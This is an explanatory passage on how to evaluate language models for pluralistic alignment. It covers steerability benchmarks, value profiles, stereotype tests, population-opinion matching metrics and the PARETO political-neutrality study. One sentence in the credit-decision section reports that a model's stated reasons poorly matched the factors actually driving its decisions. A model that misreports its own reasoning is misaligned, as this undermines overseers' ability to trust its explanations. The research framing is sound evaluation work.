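### Scoring a model on trade-offs

Many requests concern the balance between aims, such as wanting clean air in the city centre but giving access twice as much weight. Sorensen and colleagues proposed a *trade-off steerable benchmark* for this. The evaluator chooses objectives o₁, …, oₙ, each of which assigns a score to a model's replies, and a set *F* of trade-off functions that combine these scores into one. A trade-off function may be a weighted sum,

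f = w₁o₁ + … + wₙoₙ

or may pick out a single objective. Write M_f for the model after someone has steered it towards *f*. The benchmark score is

Σ f(M_f), summed over all f in F

so each steered version counts only by the standard that the user requested.

Suppose the objectives are access and clean air, and *F* contains three functions: access alone, clean air alone, and the average of both. A model that always gives the same compromise might score 0.6 on each objective, for a total of 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8. A steerable model might score 0.9 on whichever single objective the user asks for and 0.6 on both when she asks for the average, for a total of 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.4.

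However, the sum rises with general quality as well as steerability. A fixed model that scored 0.85 on both objectives would reach 2.55 and beat the steerable one without adjusting to any request. Sorensen and colleagues also define steerability directly, requiring that a model steered towards *f* score at least as high on *f* as it would if steered towards any other function in the set. The fixed model passes this test too, because all its versions are identical and the definition allows ties. To separate steerability from general quality, an evaluator can subtract from the sum the total that the model would earn if it used its best single setting for every request. The gain from steering is then 0.6 for the steerable model and 0 for both fixed ones.

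Sorensen and colleagues knew of no standard benchmark of this kind for language models in 2024. They also note, as a philosophical objection, that many value pluralists think some values can't be traded off at all. A weighted sum can't express the view of someone who regards access as a right that no amount of clean air could outweigh.

### Labels, profiles and past judgments

A user can describe a perspective with a demographic label ("a 60-year-old woman from Texas"), a written account of her values, or examples of how she has judged other cases. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares how well each kind of description predicts a person's further judgments, using six datasets of individual ratings on matters such as political opinions, hate speech and the toxicity of chatbot replies. For the written accounts, a language model summarised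 the values behind some of a person's ratings in a *value profile*.

For each kind of description, they trained a model to predict ratings that it had not seen. Their measure is the information that the description adds:

information = average of −log p without the description − average of −log p with it

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual rating. If a description raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8, −log₂ p falls from 1 to 0.32, and the description is worth 0.68 bits.

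Past judgments carried the most information. Profiles preserved over 70% of it in the four large datasets, while demographic labels usually added little. The exception was OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys, where party and ideology predict many answers and labels were more informative than profiles. For chatbot toxicity, people clustered by how much offensive language they tolerated, and these clusters cut across every demographic group. One of the four large datasets treats each value, right or duty as a person, so the evidence about real people comes from the other three and two smaller, noisier datasets.

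Kim and colleagues found a smaller advantage for profiles even on OpinionQA, when models predicted the most common answers of whole groups. Three models averaged between 51% and 57% accuracy with only a group's label, and two to five percentage points more with a profile of the group's values. Phi-4 improved from 44.5% to 57.4% for religious groups, but GLM-4 did better with the label for regions. The profiles also contained more information than the labels, since Kim and colleagues built them from a sample of each group's survey answers.

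Past judgments predict best, but a user can't easily see what a model has inferred from them, whereas she can read a profile and correct it. Being able to correct it matters because several different values may explain the same ratings, and the language model that writes the profile has to guess between them. A person who opposes a new car-free street may care about disabled neighbours, shopkeepers or her own commute. Profiles also put privacy at risk, and Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues suggest that people might write their own, or answer an interviewer's questions, so that they decide what to reveal. Another argument for profiles is that they describe values, which people can choose, unlike their country of birth.

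A profile should also change the predictions in a way that makes sense to a reader. When predicting whether a person would call it moral to refuse a vaccine, the model gave a 92% probability to "moral" with a profile that stressed individual liberty, and 94% to "immoral" with one that stressed the collective good. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues tested many such pairs by asking another language model to match profiles to predictions, and it succeeded in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that the predictions move in the expected direction, but it can't establish whether the people concerned would recognise themselves. The study leaves that question to future work.

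### Stereotypes and how to detect them

A group label can hide disagreement within the group. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that steering models towards groups flattened the differences between members and could produce stereotypes. The risk is greater with broader labels. A narrower label, such as "a wheelchair user who drives and runs a shop in the centre", may help, but evaluators then have to test the combination of traits as well as each trait.

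Model graders are poorly suited to detecting stereotyped replies. If the model that writes a reply and the model that grades it have learned the same stereotype from similar texts, the grader will rate the reply as faithful. Fluency and strong opinions aren't evidence of faithfulness either, since a caricature usually has both.

People who hold a view are better judges of how well it is portrayed. In a post on Econlib (2011), the economist Bryan Caplan proposed using their judgment in an *ideological Turing test*, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human. He was replying to Paul Krugman, who had claimed that liberals can explain conservative positions but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan would join a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who was not really a liberal.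 Krugman would face the same test among libertarians.

Caplan meant his test for people, but an evaluator could use an assistant as the impostor. The assistant would answer as a wheelchair user alongside five real ones, and other wheelchair users would question all six and vote on which one is the impostor. Random guessing would identify the assistant one time in six, so a rate well above 17% would count against the portrayal. The voters have to belong to the group being portrayed because, as a reader commented below Caplan's post, a liberal posing as a conservative will probably fool liberals more easily than conservatives.

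In such a test, voters might spot the assistant by its polished prose, so the evaluator should have all the answers edited into a similar style. An assistant that always gives the stereotypical view might also pass in a single conversation, because some members of the group really do hold that view. The evaluator would therefore need to run many conversations and compare the range of the assistant's answers with the range among real members. For a strict ethical doctrine, agreement with expert adherents matters more than matching the range of members' views.

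### When the decision matches but the reasons don't

An organisation may want an assistant to apply its policy, and it has a record of past decisions to compare with. Checking only whether the assistant reaches the same decisions can mislead, because it may reach them for different reasons and then go wrong on new cases. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested for this by estimating how much weight the organisation and the model each give to the facts of a case. They fitted the same kind of statistical model to both sets of decisions, which yields a list of weights β for each, and compared the lists by their cosine similarity:

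similarity = (β_org · β_model) / (‖β_org‖ ‖β_model‖)

A value of 1 means both weigh the facts in the same proportions, 0 means the weights are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposed.

In one experiment, five models judged 600 old German credit applications, half of which the bank had rated good risks. The models' accuracy ranged only from 44% to 54%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 approved 5.5% of the applicants while GPT-5.4 Mini approved 68%. Weller and Barkett take this as evidence that accuracy can hide differences in policy. The evidence is weak because all five models were close to the 50% that guessing achieves. On a balanced set of cases, a model that approves or rejects almost everybody will be right about half the time.

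Their other experiment, with ten models and 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, had the opposite result. The models' similarity to the court's weights ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and models with more similar weights tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.85. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would have given much the same order as ranking them by similarity. Weller and Barkett then gave the models a description of the court's weights, which they had derived from its past decisions. This raised the similarity of GPT-5.4 Nano, the least similar model, by 0.91, and that of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.68.

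The same step had little effect on the credit decisions, where no model's similarity rose above 0.21. The models did give more weight to ordinary signs of risk, such as the state of the applicant's bank account and the length of the loan. But they didn't adopt the weight the bank gave to whether the applicant was a foreign worker, and four of the five gave it less weight than before. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled this fact highly important in 57% of cases, so its stated reasons were a poor guide to its decisions. The models may have avoided the bank's policy because it was discriminatory, or they may be unable to follow an unfamiliar policy closely. Weller and Barkett can't tell these explanations apart because the models do so badly at the task as a whole.

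## Matching how a population answers

A city council planning more car-free streets may want to know how residents will respond before it pays for a consultation. A model that gave each answer as often as residents do would be a cheap way to estimate the 50/30/20 split. A list of positions or a faithful reply from one perspective wouldn't show those proportions.

Population matching is most useful to people who want to learn what a population thinks. A survey researcher can pilot a questionnaire on a model to look for questions that nearly everyone answers alike. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, adds the example of a Californian voter who wants to know how a ballot measure with little polling is likely to fare.

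Matching also preserves minority answers. A model that always gives the most common answer makes a divided public look unanimous. text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the early days of this research, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers on approval of Joe Biden were over 99% favourable, which exaggerated his support among the liberals it resembled most.

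That finding comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which introduced the usual method. They turned 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center into a dataset called OpinionQA, and used it to compare nine models with the American public and with 60 groups within it. Even the least typical of the 60 groups was closer to the public than any of the models. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. The models in these studies are now obsolete, but researchers still use both datasets and much of the procedure.

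### From survey shares to a score

The evaluator first computes the share of people who chose each answer, weighting respondents to correct for groups the survey reached too often or too rarely. Next, the evaluator asks the model the same multiple-choice question and estimates how often it would choose each option. Santurkar and colleagues left out the option of refusing to answer, rescaled the other shares to add up to 1, and compared refusals separately. Finally, the evaluator measures the distance between the two sets of shares for each question and averages it over all the questions.

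The simplest distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ × Σ |m(y | x, g) − h(y | x, g)|, summed over all answers *y*

It equals the share of the model's replies that would have to change for the two sets to match. For a model that always says "expand broadly", it is

½ × (|1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.3| + |0 − 0.2|) = 0.5

A model that picks one of the three positions at random gives each a third of the replies, so its distance is

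½ × (|0.33 − 0.5| + |0.33 − 0.3| + |0.33 − 0.2|) ≈ 0.17

The random model uses no information about car-free streets or the city, yet its score is three times better. Random guessing also scores well on other questions that split the public fairly evenly. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about a population, unless the evaluator also reports how a random guess would have scored.

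### Choosing a distance

Total variation treats all wrong answers as equally wrong, even though most survey answers have an order. Santurkar and colleagues rejected it for this reason. If everybody in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to the survey result than one that always answers "not at all", but both have a total variation of 1.

They used the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the least work needed to turn one set of shares into the other. Work is the share moved times the number of steps it moves. Dividing by the largest possible number of steps puts the result between 0 and 1. With four ordered answers, the largest possible number of steps is three, so the model that says "a fair amount" has a distance of 1/3 because it is one step away, and the other model has a distance of 1 because it is three steps away.

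Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both sets of shares with their average. If *a* is the average of *m* and *h*, then

JS = ½ × Σ m log₂(m/a) + ½ × Σ h log₂(h/a)

It also runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the order of the positions. Unlike total variation, it gives extra weight to answers that one side never gives, so it is useful when the concern is that a minority view will disappear. The table shows all three measures for the car-free streets example, with the positions ordered as broad expansion, exemptions, no change.

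| The model's shares | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 70 / 30 / 0 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 30 / 50 / 20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The third and fourth models have the same total variation, but the third never gives the answer chosen by the 20% who want no change, and its Jensen–Shannon divergence is about three times the fourth's. The first two models have the same Wasserstein distance because the second always gives the middle answer, which is never more than one step from anyone's answer.

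Wasserstein distance is the better choice for ordered scales, such as "a great deal" to "not at all". For answers with no natural order, an evaluator needs one of the other two. Jo follows this rule, using Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA and total variation for questions from the game show *Family Feud*. When 100 people were asked what people read besides books, for example, 49 named magazines and 43 named newspapers.

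Researchers often report Wasserstein results as a score, 1 minus the distance, which makes them look better than they are. For example, the random guesser in the last row would score 0.85.

### Three ways to read a model's answers

A survey directly gives the share of people who pick each answer, but an evaluator has to choose how to get the model's shares. The three common methods often give different results.

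- *Token probabilities*. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The evaluator reads off the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and so on.
- *Repeated sampling*. The evaluator asks the same question many times and counts the answers.
- *Stated percentages*. The evaluator asks the model to write down what percentage of the group would choose each option.

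Token probabilities and repeated sampling should agree over many samples if the model replies with a single letter and the evaluator doesn't adjust the model's randomness. In practice, samples are often small. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, drew five answers per question. If a model matched the city's views on car-free streets perfectly, five answers would still give an average total variation of about 0.25, and thirty answers about 0.10. With five draws, a perfect model would look worse than a random guesser whose shares the evaluator knew exactly. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, to 0.7. Values below the neutral 1 make the most likely answers even more frequent.

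Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a biased coin to show how much a model's measured distribution depends on the method used to get it. They told a model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from those in the prompt, but the model came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips in one reply or stated the probabilities. The model therefore had the right information, but its token probabilities for a single flip didn't reflect it.

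They then tested five models on OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books. The models had to answer as members of a group, such as Democrats or the people of a particular country. Average total variation was as follows:

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
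| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

A uniform guess, which gives every option the same share, scored 0.363, better than the token probabilities of all three models but worse than every other result in the table. Anyone who read only token probabilities, as the 2023 studies did, would have concluded that these models predict public opinion worse than a uniform guess. The middle column somewhat understates the models' accuracy, because even 30 answers drawn from the true human shares would be off by 0.115.

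For GPT-4, most of the error in token probabilities came from overconfidence. Raising the temperature, which evens out the probabilities without changing their order, reduced its distance from 0.550 to 0.273. The same change reduced Llama 3's distance only from 0.495 to 0.469, so overconfidence can't fully explain the error.

Even the best results are poor for forecasting. On a yes-or-no ballot measure, a total variation of 0.226 means predicting a 50% vote as 27% or 73%. Most of the test questions were chosen because groups disagree about them, so errors on ordinary questions may be smaller. Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to guess the shares for OpinionQA and the book survey, and the workers were off by 0.250 on average, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would replace an opinion poll with people's guesses about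 what others think.

Asking a model to speak for a group also produced stereotypes. Models answering as Democrats overestimated how much Democrats read. For the average book, they estimated that 13% of Democrats would choose "very unlikely to read", but 33% did. The error was much smaller when the prompt included the group's real answers to five similar questions.

### When stated percentages and actual answers disagree

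These results suggest using stated percentages, which is good advice for estimating public opinion. But a model can describe a public well and still answer quite differently itself. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) had three models predict the opinion of a particular country on World Values Survey questions. The answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest token probability on 37% of questions.

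Stated percentages were hardly better than token probabilities at identifying a country's most common answer, but they came closer to the spread of human answers. Liu and colleagues measured how even each set of shares was, from 0 if one answer gets everything to 1 if all answers are equally common. Human answers averaged 0.77. The models' stated percentages were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and their token probabilities were much too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

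To get a single set of shares, they propose a blend of the two:

blended share = w × token probability + (1 − w) × stated percentage

They chose *w* so that the blend usually had the same top answer as the token probabilities. Across six models and the three datasets that Meister and colleagues used, the top answers matched on 95.6% of questions, up from 71.6% for stated percentages alone. But the total variation distance from human opinion rose from 0.288 to 0.338, not far below the 0.363 that Meister and colleagues found for a uniform guess.

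It is not clear who should use the blend. A council that wants to predict residents' views should use the stated percentages, since they are closer to what people think. Someone who wants to know what an assistant tells its users should look at its actual answers. However, the blend's country scores track a separate test of cultural knowledge better than scores from stated percentages do in 10 of 12 comparisons, though that test covered only 11 countries.

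### Why Mongolia came second

Liu and colleagues began with a ranking of 66 countries and regions by how well their answers matched the percentages that OLMo 3.1, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave when the prompt named no country. Mongolia came second, ahead of every English-speaking country except the United States, although the model had seen almost no text in Mongolian.

This is because Mongolians' answers are spread unusually evenly over the options. OLMo's stated percentages are also spread evenly, so they match those answers whether or not the model has any information about Mongolia. The scores below are 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, so higher is better.

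| | Uniform guess | OLMo 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.879 | 0.875 |
| United States | 0.800 | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.906 |
| Myanmar | 0.750 | 0.767 | 0.783 | 0.772 |

Subtracting the first column shows that the three models improve on a uniform guess by 0.09 to 0.11 for the United States but by only 0.01 to 0.03 for Mongolia. The improvement for Mongolia is about the same as for Myanmar, which is near the bottom of the ranking. The blend makes a similar correction and moves Mongolia from second to tenth for OLMo, but the subtraction is simpler and needs no access to token probabilities.

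### Errors that cancel between groups

A model may also match a population as a whole while misrepresenting the groups in it, as in the example from Wu and Bodhwani of a model that reverses two equal groups, one 80% in favour and the other 20%. Total variation is 0 for the whole city, but within each group it is

½ × (|0.2 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.2|) = 0.6

A model that ignored the groups and answered yes half the time for everyone would have the same perfect overall score as the model that has the groups backwards, but its distance in each group would be only 0.3.

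Measuring the distance within each group and then averaging solves this. If each group counts in proportion to its size, the average can never be smaller than the distance for the whole population, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. The groups must include everybody without overlapping, which rules out a set such as men, women, Democrats and Republicans, because it would count most people twice.

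No single set of answers can match groups that disagree. As Santurkar and colleagues note, a model can't match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion unless somebody tells it which group to answer for. When they told models which group to answer for, the match improved only modestly, and the models still imitated some groups better than others.

### How well models match Asian publics

Most work on population matching has concerned Americans and used English. In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) used token probabilities to compare several models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. They report that GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about a 95% match with public opinion on non-religious questions and 90% on religious ones, and conclude that the models do worst on religion.

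Their breakdown doesn't support this conclusion. The scores they report for all non-religious questions, 95.2% for GPT-4o Mini and 94.6% for Gemini, are identical to the scores for questions about government and politics. On questions about age, income and other demographic topics, GPT-4o Mini scored 88.8%, below its 90.2% on religion. Gemini scored 89.5% on the remaining non-religious questions, slightly below its 89.9% on religion. The percentages are also Wasserstein scores, and a uniform guess might score 80% or more on such surveys, as it does for the United States and Mongolia.

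The prompt's language affected how closely models matched local opinion. When Shankar and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 about religion in Sinhala instead of English, its Jensen–Shannon divergence from Sri Lankan opinion fell from 0.47 to 0.32. Asking a very small Llama model in Chinese lowered its divergence from Taiwanese opinion only from 0.88 to 0.81, which is still close to no overlap.

The same table gives the Llama model a Wasserstein score of 0.95 for Taiwan. This score and the divergence can't describe the same questions, because with five ordered answers, a score of 0.95 means total variation is at most 0.2, and Jensen–Shannon divergence is never larger than total variation. The score probably covers non-religious questions, while the divergence probably covers religious ones. A reader who saw only the score would think the model represented Taiwan almost perfectly.

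### Correcting a model with survey data

If a model's errors follow a pattern, a few real survey results may be enough to correct them. Kambhatla and colleagues tested this with 15 models and three surveys, on public health, American opinion and values around the world. They fit a regression that uses the share a model gives an answer to predict the share of people who choose it. If the model gives an answer a share of 0.6 and people give it 0.25, those two numbers form one training example, so a question with four answers supplies four examples. They then use the regression to adjust the model's shares on new questions, and rescale the shares for each question to add up to 1.

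The correction improved the match in about 95% of settings, by an average of 16.3 points on a Wasserstein scale from 0 to 100. Between one and ten real examples were enough. Telling the model which demographic group to answer for didn't help consistently. The correction also worsened the match for some groups.

A large part of the gain may come from spreading the models' shares more evenly across the answers. The regression uses only the size of a share, not which answer it belongs to, so it can't learn that a model underrates one particular opinion. On the World Values Survey, with no demographic group in the prompt, five models and three ways of reading their answers produced 15 scores, ranging from 39.6 to 86.6 before correction. After correction, nine of the 15 were exactly 80.3, as would be expected if the regression had learned to ignore the model and make a uniform guess, giving every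 answer the same share. Some results were better than that, including an average of 83.9 for stated percentages when the prompt named a group, so the models contributed some information.

Training can change a model's answers more deeply. Jo trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to reproduce the share of people who gave each answer in OpinionQA. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the temperature alone lowered it to 0.17, so more evenly spread answers could account for about half of this gain too. Training on one topic improved the match on another when people's opinions on the two were related, such as politics and trust in institutions.

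As a side effect of separate training on answers from *Family Feud*, the model lost much of its ability to write creatively. A developer who wants to match a population might therefore do better to keep a separate model for simulations, although the evidence comes from one very small model.

### Open-ended text

Surveys offer a fixed set of answers, but users mostly ask for free text, which has no options to count. Santurkar and colleagues asked at the start whether a match on multiple-choice questions carries over to ordinary conversation, and the question is still open.

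In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) propose a way to compare free text without sorting it into categories. They convert each text into a point so that texts with similar content lie close together. They report the share of human texts that have at least one of the model's texts within a certain distance, and the share of the model's texts that lie near any human text.

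In one illustration, four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model's suggestions cover three of the four human answers, and two of its three suggestions are similar to a human answer.

They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three creative tasks: finding unusual uses for objects, listing unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. On average, the models' texts came near 35%, 39% and 47% of the human texts, respectively. A second human sample of the same size came near about 89% on each task. At least 94% of the models' texts were near some human text, so the models rarely wrote anything outlandish. They mostly stayed near the centre of what people write and missed the more unusual texts. On the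 object task, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the share of human answers that the models came near from 21% to 50%, while the share of the models' answers near a human one fell from 97% to 92%.

This test doesn't measure how often a model gives each answer, although Yang and colleagues describe it as a test of population matching. A model that suggested the lasso 99 times and the swing once would cover the same human answers as one that suggested each equally often. The two measures are closer to coverage and validity, applied to texts instead of viewpoints. The results do show that a model can lose minority answers in free text as well as in surveys, at least when small models do creative work, but opinions and larger models need separate tests.

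### One person sees one draw

A council or a researcher looks at many answers at once, but a resident who asks an assistant whether she should support the car-free plan sees only one. If the assistant matches the city, it picks the position she hears at random, in proportion to how many residents hold it, and she may get the opposite advice if she asks again tomorrow. She can't tell from either reply that it was chosen by chance. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that matching a population does not guarantee an appropriate reply for any particular user.

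Matching doesn't even maximise the chance that users hear their own view. If residents and replies both split 50/30/20, a random resident gets a reply that agrees with her own position with probability

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

An assistant that always argued for broad expansion would agree with 50% of residents.

A defender of matching can reply that it benefits the city rather than the individual. If everyone consults the same assistant and it always recommends exemptions, it may gradually pull the city towards exemptions. An assistant that matches the city recommends each position in proportion to the support it already has. This is a serious argument, but each user would have to accept arbitrary advice for the sake of public debate. A simpler way to avoid favouring one side is to describe all three positions and state how many residents hold each. Everyone then gets the same reply instead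 of one picked at random. This approach also uses stated percentages, which are more accurate than the other readings, although the assistant should cite a real survey if there is one.

The other main objection is that populations hold harmful views. If a fifth of a population holds a prejudice, an assistant that matches the population has to express it in a fifth of its replies on the subject. Santurkar and colleagues warn that matching a group closely may mean matching its racism, and that perfectly reproducing human opinion would reproduce human biases too. They offer OpinionQA for finding out how models behave, and advise against treating it as a score to maximise.

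Developers can remove prejudiced answers and rescale the rest. If three answers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the developer removes the 20% answer, the other two shares become 62.5% and 37.5%. The assistant then matches only the people whose answers the developer allows, and its total variation distance from the whole population is 0.2. This restriction is reasonable for an assistant that gives advice, but it would ruin the results for a researcher who wants to know how common the prejudice is.

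## Finding an answer that opposing sides both approve

An assistant that a whole city consults has to keep the trust of residents who disagree with each other. If drivers believe it favours cyclists, they will ignore what it tells them about car-free streets, including the parts that both groups would accept. Stray and colleagues borrow from mediation the idea that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of every side. On this view, the test of whether an answer is neutral is whether people on both sides say they approve of it.

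Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, had already proposed this test after rejecting two simpler ones. The first would forbid assistants to influence anyone's politics. In a 2024 experiment he cites, talking with language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. A model trained to have no such effect would learn to withhold good arguments and relevant facts, because these change minds. The second test would have assistants state only facts, but a writer can mislead people by choosing which true statements to include, so this rule leaves most of the problem unsolved.

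Stray models his approach on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which the main parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately and as fully as space permits. The parties can still disagree with each other, because each judges how the article treats its own position, which it knows best. Stray's moral argument is that the people who hold these positions deserve equal respect, though he doesn't claim the positions are equally good, and that an assistant needs a default for the many disputes its developer never thought about.

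Some critics consider neutrality the wrong word for this. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality can't exist, partly because staying silent can also help one side, and that developers can only approximate it. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* instead uses the mediators' term "multi-partiality", which means engaging fairly with all sides without treating them as morally equivalent. Stray also uses that term with approval, so the disagreement is mostly about the name. Passing his test shows only that particular groups accept an answer, which an evaluator can check.

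### The definition of maximum equal approval

Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval that two opposing sides give to response *y* when a user asks *x*. A response is on the Pareto frontier P(x) if no other response raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. The response with maximum equal approval is

y* = the response in P(x) with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Both parts of the definition are necessary. A reply that insulted both drivers and cyclists might have a gap of zero, but it would be far below the frontier. A speech for the cyclists might be on the frontier, since any change that pleased drivers would lose some of the cyclists' approval, but its gap would be large.

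If a writer can adjust a response in small steps and can make it favour either side, Stray and colleagues expect the frontier to cross the line of equal approval at exactly one point. No other response gets higher approval from its less satisfied side. Both sides' scores are equal at this point, so a response with a higher minimum score would have to score higher with both sides, and no response can do that against one on the frontier. In practice, an evaluator can compare only the responses that people have rated, and the best of these may be well short of the optimum.

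### How the PARETO study tested it

Stray and colleagues collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 participants in the United States and released them as the PARETO dataset. It covers 20 political issues, including abortion, gun control and student debt. Each issue has ten prompts, two at each of five levels from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. Nearly all the prompts come from Reddit posts, and many are loaded, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

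Each of the 200 prompts received eight short responses, for a total of 1,600. Five were default responses from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one response that argued for the policy, one that argued against it, and a balanced one. To make the balanced response, it condensed the two one-sided responses into two paragraphs of equal length and put them between a short opening and a closing that took no side.

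Participants stated their own position on four issues and rated one response on each. The main measure was agreement with "I approve of this AI response", on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement). A score of 0.68 is an average rating between "neither agree nor disagree" (0.5) and "agree" (0.75), not the percentage of people who approved. Stray originally proposed measuring the percentage on each side who said that an answer fairly included their view among others, which is easier for an opponent to grant than approval.

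The study assigned participants to sides by their position on each issue, regardless of party. Developers' bias tests usually assume a single divide between left and right, but most participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others.

### What both sides approved

The table gives average approval over all 20 issues. The last two columns show how often each response was on the frontier formed by the eight responses Stray and colleagues tested, and how often it was the one with maximum equal approval.

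| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| GPT, one-sided conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
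| GPT, one-sided liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |

Grok's default is as even as the balanced response, but both sides liked the balanced response more, by 0.08 each. A test that measured only the gap in approval between the sides would score the two responses the same. Grok's evenness is also partly an effect of averaging. Its responses pleased the liberal side more on abortion and universal basic income, and the conservative side more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. These leanings cancel out over 20 issues, much as errors about two groups can cancel out when answers are compared with those of a whole population.

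The other four defaults pleased liberals more than conservatives, and GPT's had the largest gap. GPT's default also allows the cleanest comparison with the balanced response, because GPT wrote both. Balancing raised approval among conservatives by 0.08 and lowered it among liberals by 0.03.

The balanced response was best on 12 of the 20 issues, and the result was the same when Stray and colleagues measured imbalance by the ratio of the two scores or by the lower score alone. On the other eight issues, a default response from GPT, Gemini or Claude was best. These counts are less certain than the averages because each kind of response received only about 190 approval ratings per issue, or roughly 95 from each side if the sides were equal in size. If individual ratings typically differ from their average by 0.3, chance alone would move a side's score on one issue by about 0.03, which is enough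 to change which response is best when the scores are close.

A user might still prefer an assistant that simply agrees with her. To estimate how strong this preference would be, Stray and colleagues compared approval of the balanced response with approval of the one that argued for the participant's own side. The balanced response scored about 8% lower with both groups, at 0.68 versus 0.74 for conservatives and 0.69 versus 0.75 for liberals. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for the conservative side on abortion and 14% for the liberal side on cutting police budgets. Since the balanced response always gave both sides a paragraph, Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote that school vouchers have no second side to consider, because their supporters are wrong. Even so, every issue had at least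 one response that scored above 0.60 with both sides.

Participants also rated the statement "This AI response is fair", and the loss on that rating was at most 2%. People found a response that argued only for their own side about as fair as a balanced one. Readers are poor at noticing a bias in their own favour, which is a good reason to ask both sides.

The target is meant to protect users' trust, and the evidence that it does is encouraging but limited. Participants who approved of a response were more likely to say that they trusted the AI and would use it again, but they had read only one short answer to someone else's question. Nobody has yet followed users over months to see whether balanced answers keep both sides using the same assistant.

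### Why not maximise average approval?

Maximum equal approval is one way to combine the judgments of people who disagree, and there are many others. Sorensen and colleagues describe a general kind of test, the jury-pluralistic benchmark. An evaluator picks a jury, meaning the people whose judgments count, and each juror *i* gives a response a score jᵢ. A *welfare function*, a term from economics, then turns the scores into one number. For a jury of *n* people, a common family of these functions is

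w = ( (1/n) × Σ jᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

where α sets how much the function cares about inequality. With α = 0 it is the ordinary average. As α grows, low scores count for more, until at infinity only the least satisfied juror matters. (At α = 1 the formula breaks down, and the *n*th root of the product of the scores takes its place.)

The choice of function makes a large difference when one side has most of the users. Suppose that 90% of an assistant's users are on the liberal side of an issue and 10% on the conservative side, and give everybody the average score of their side in PARETO. For the one-sided liberal response, average approval is

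0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.72

and for the balanced response it is

0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.69

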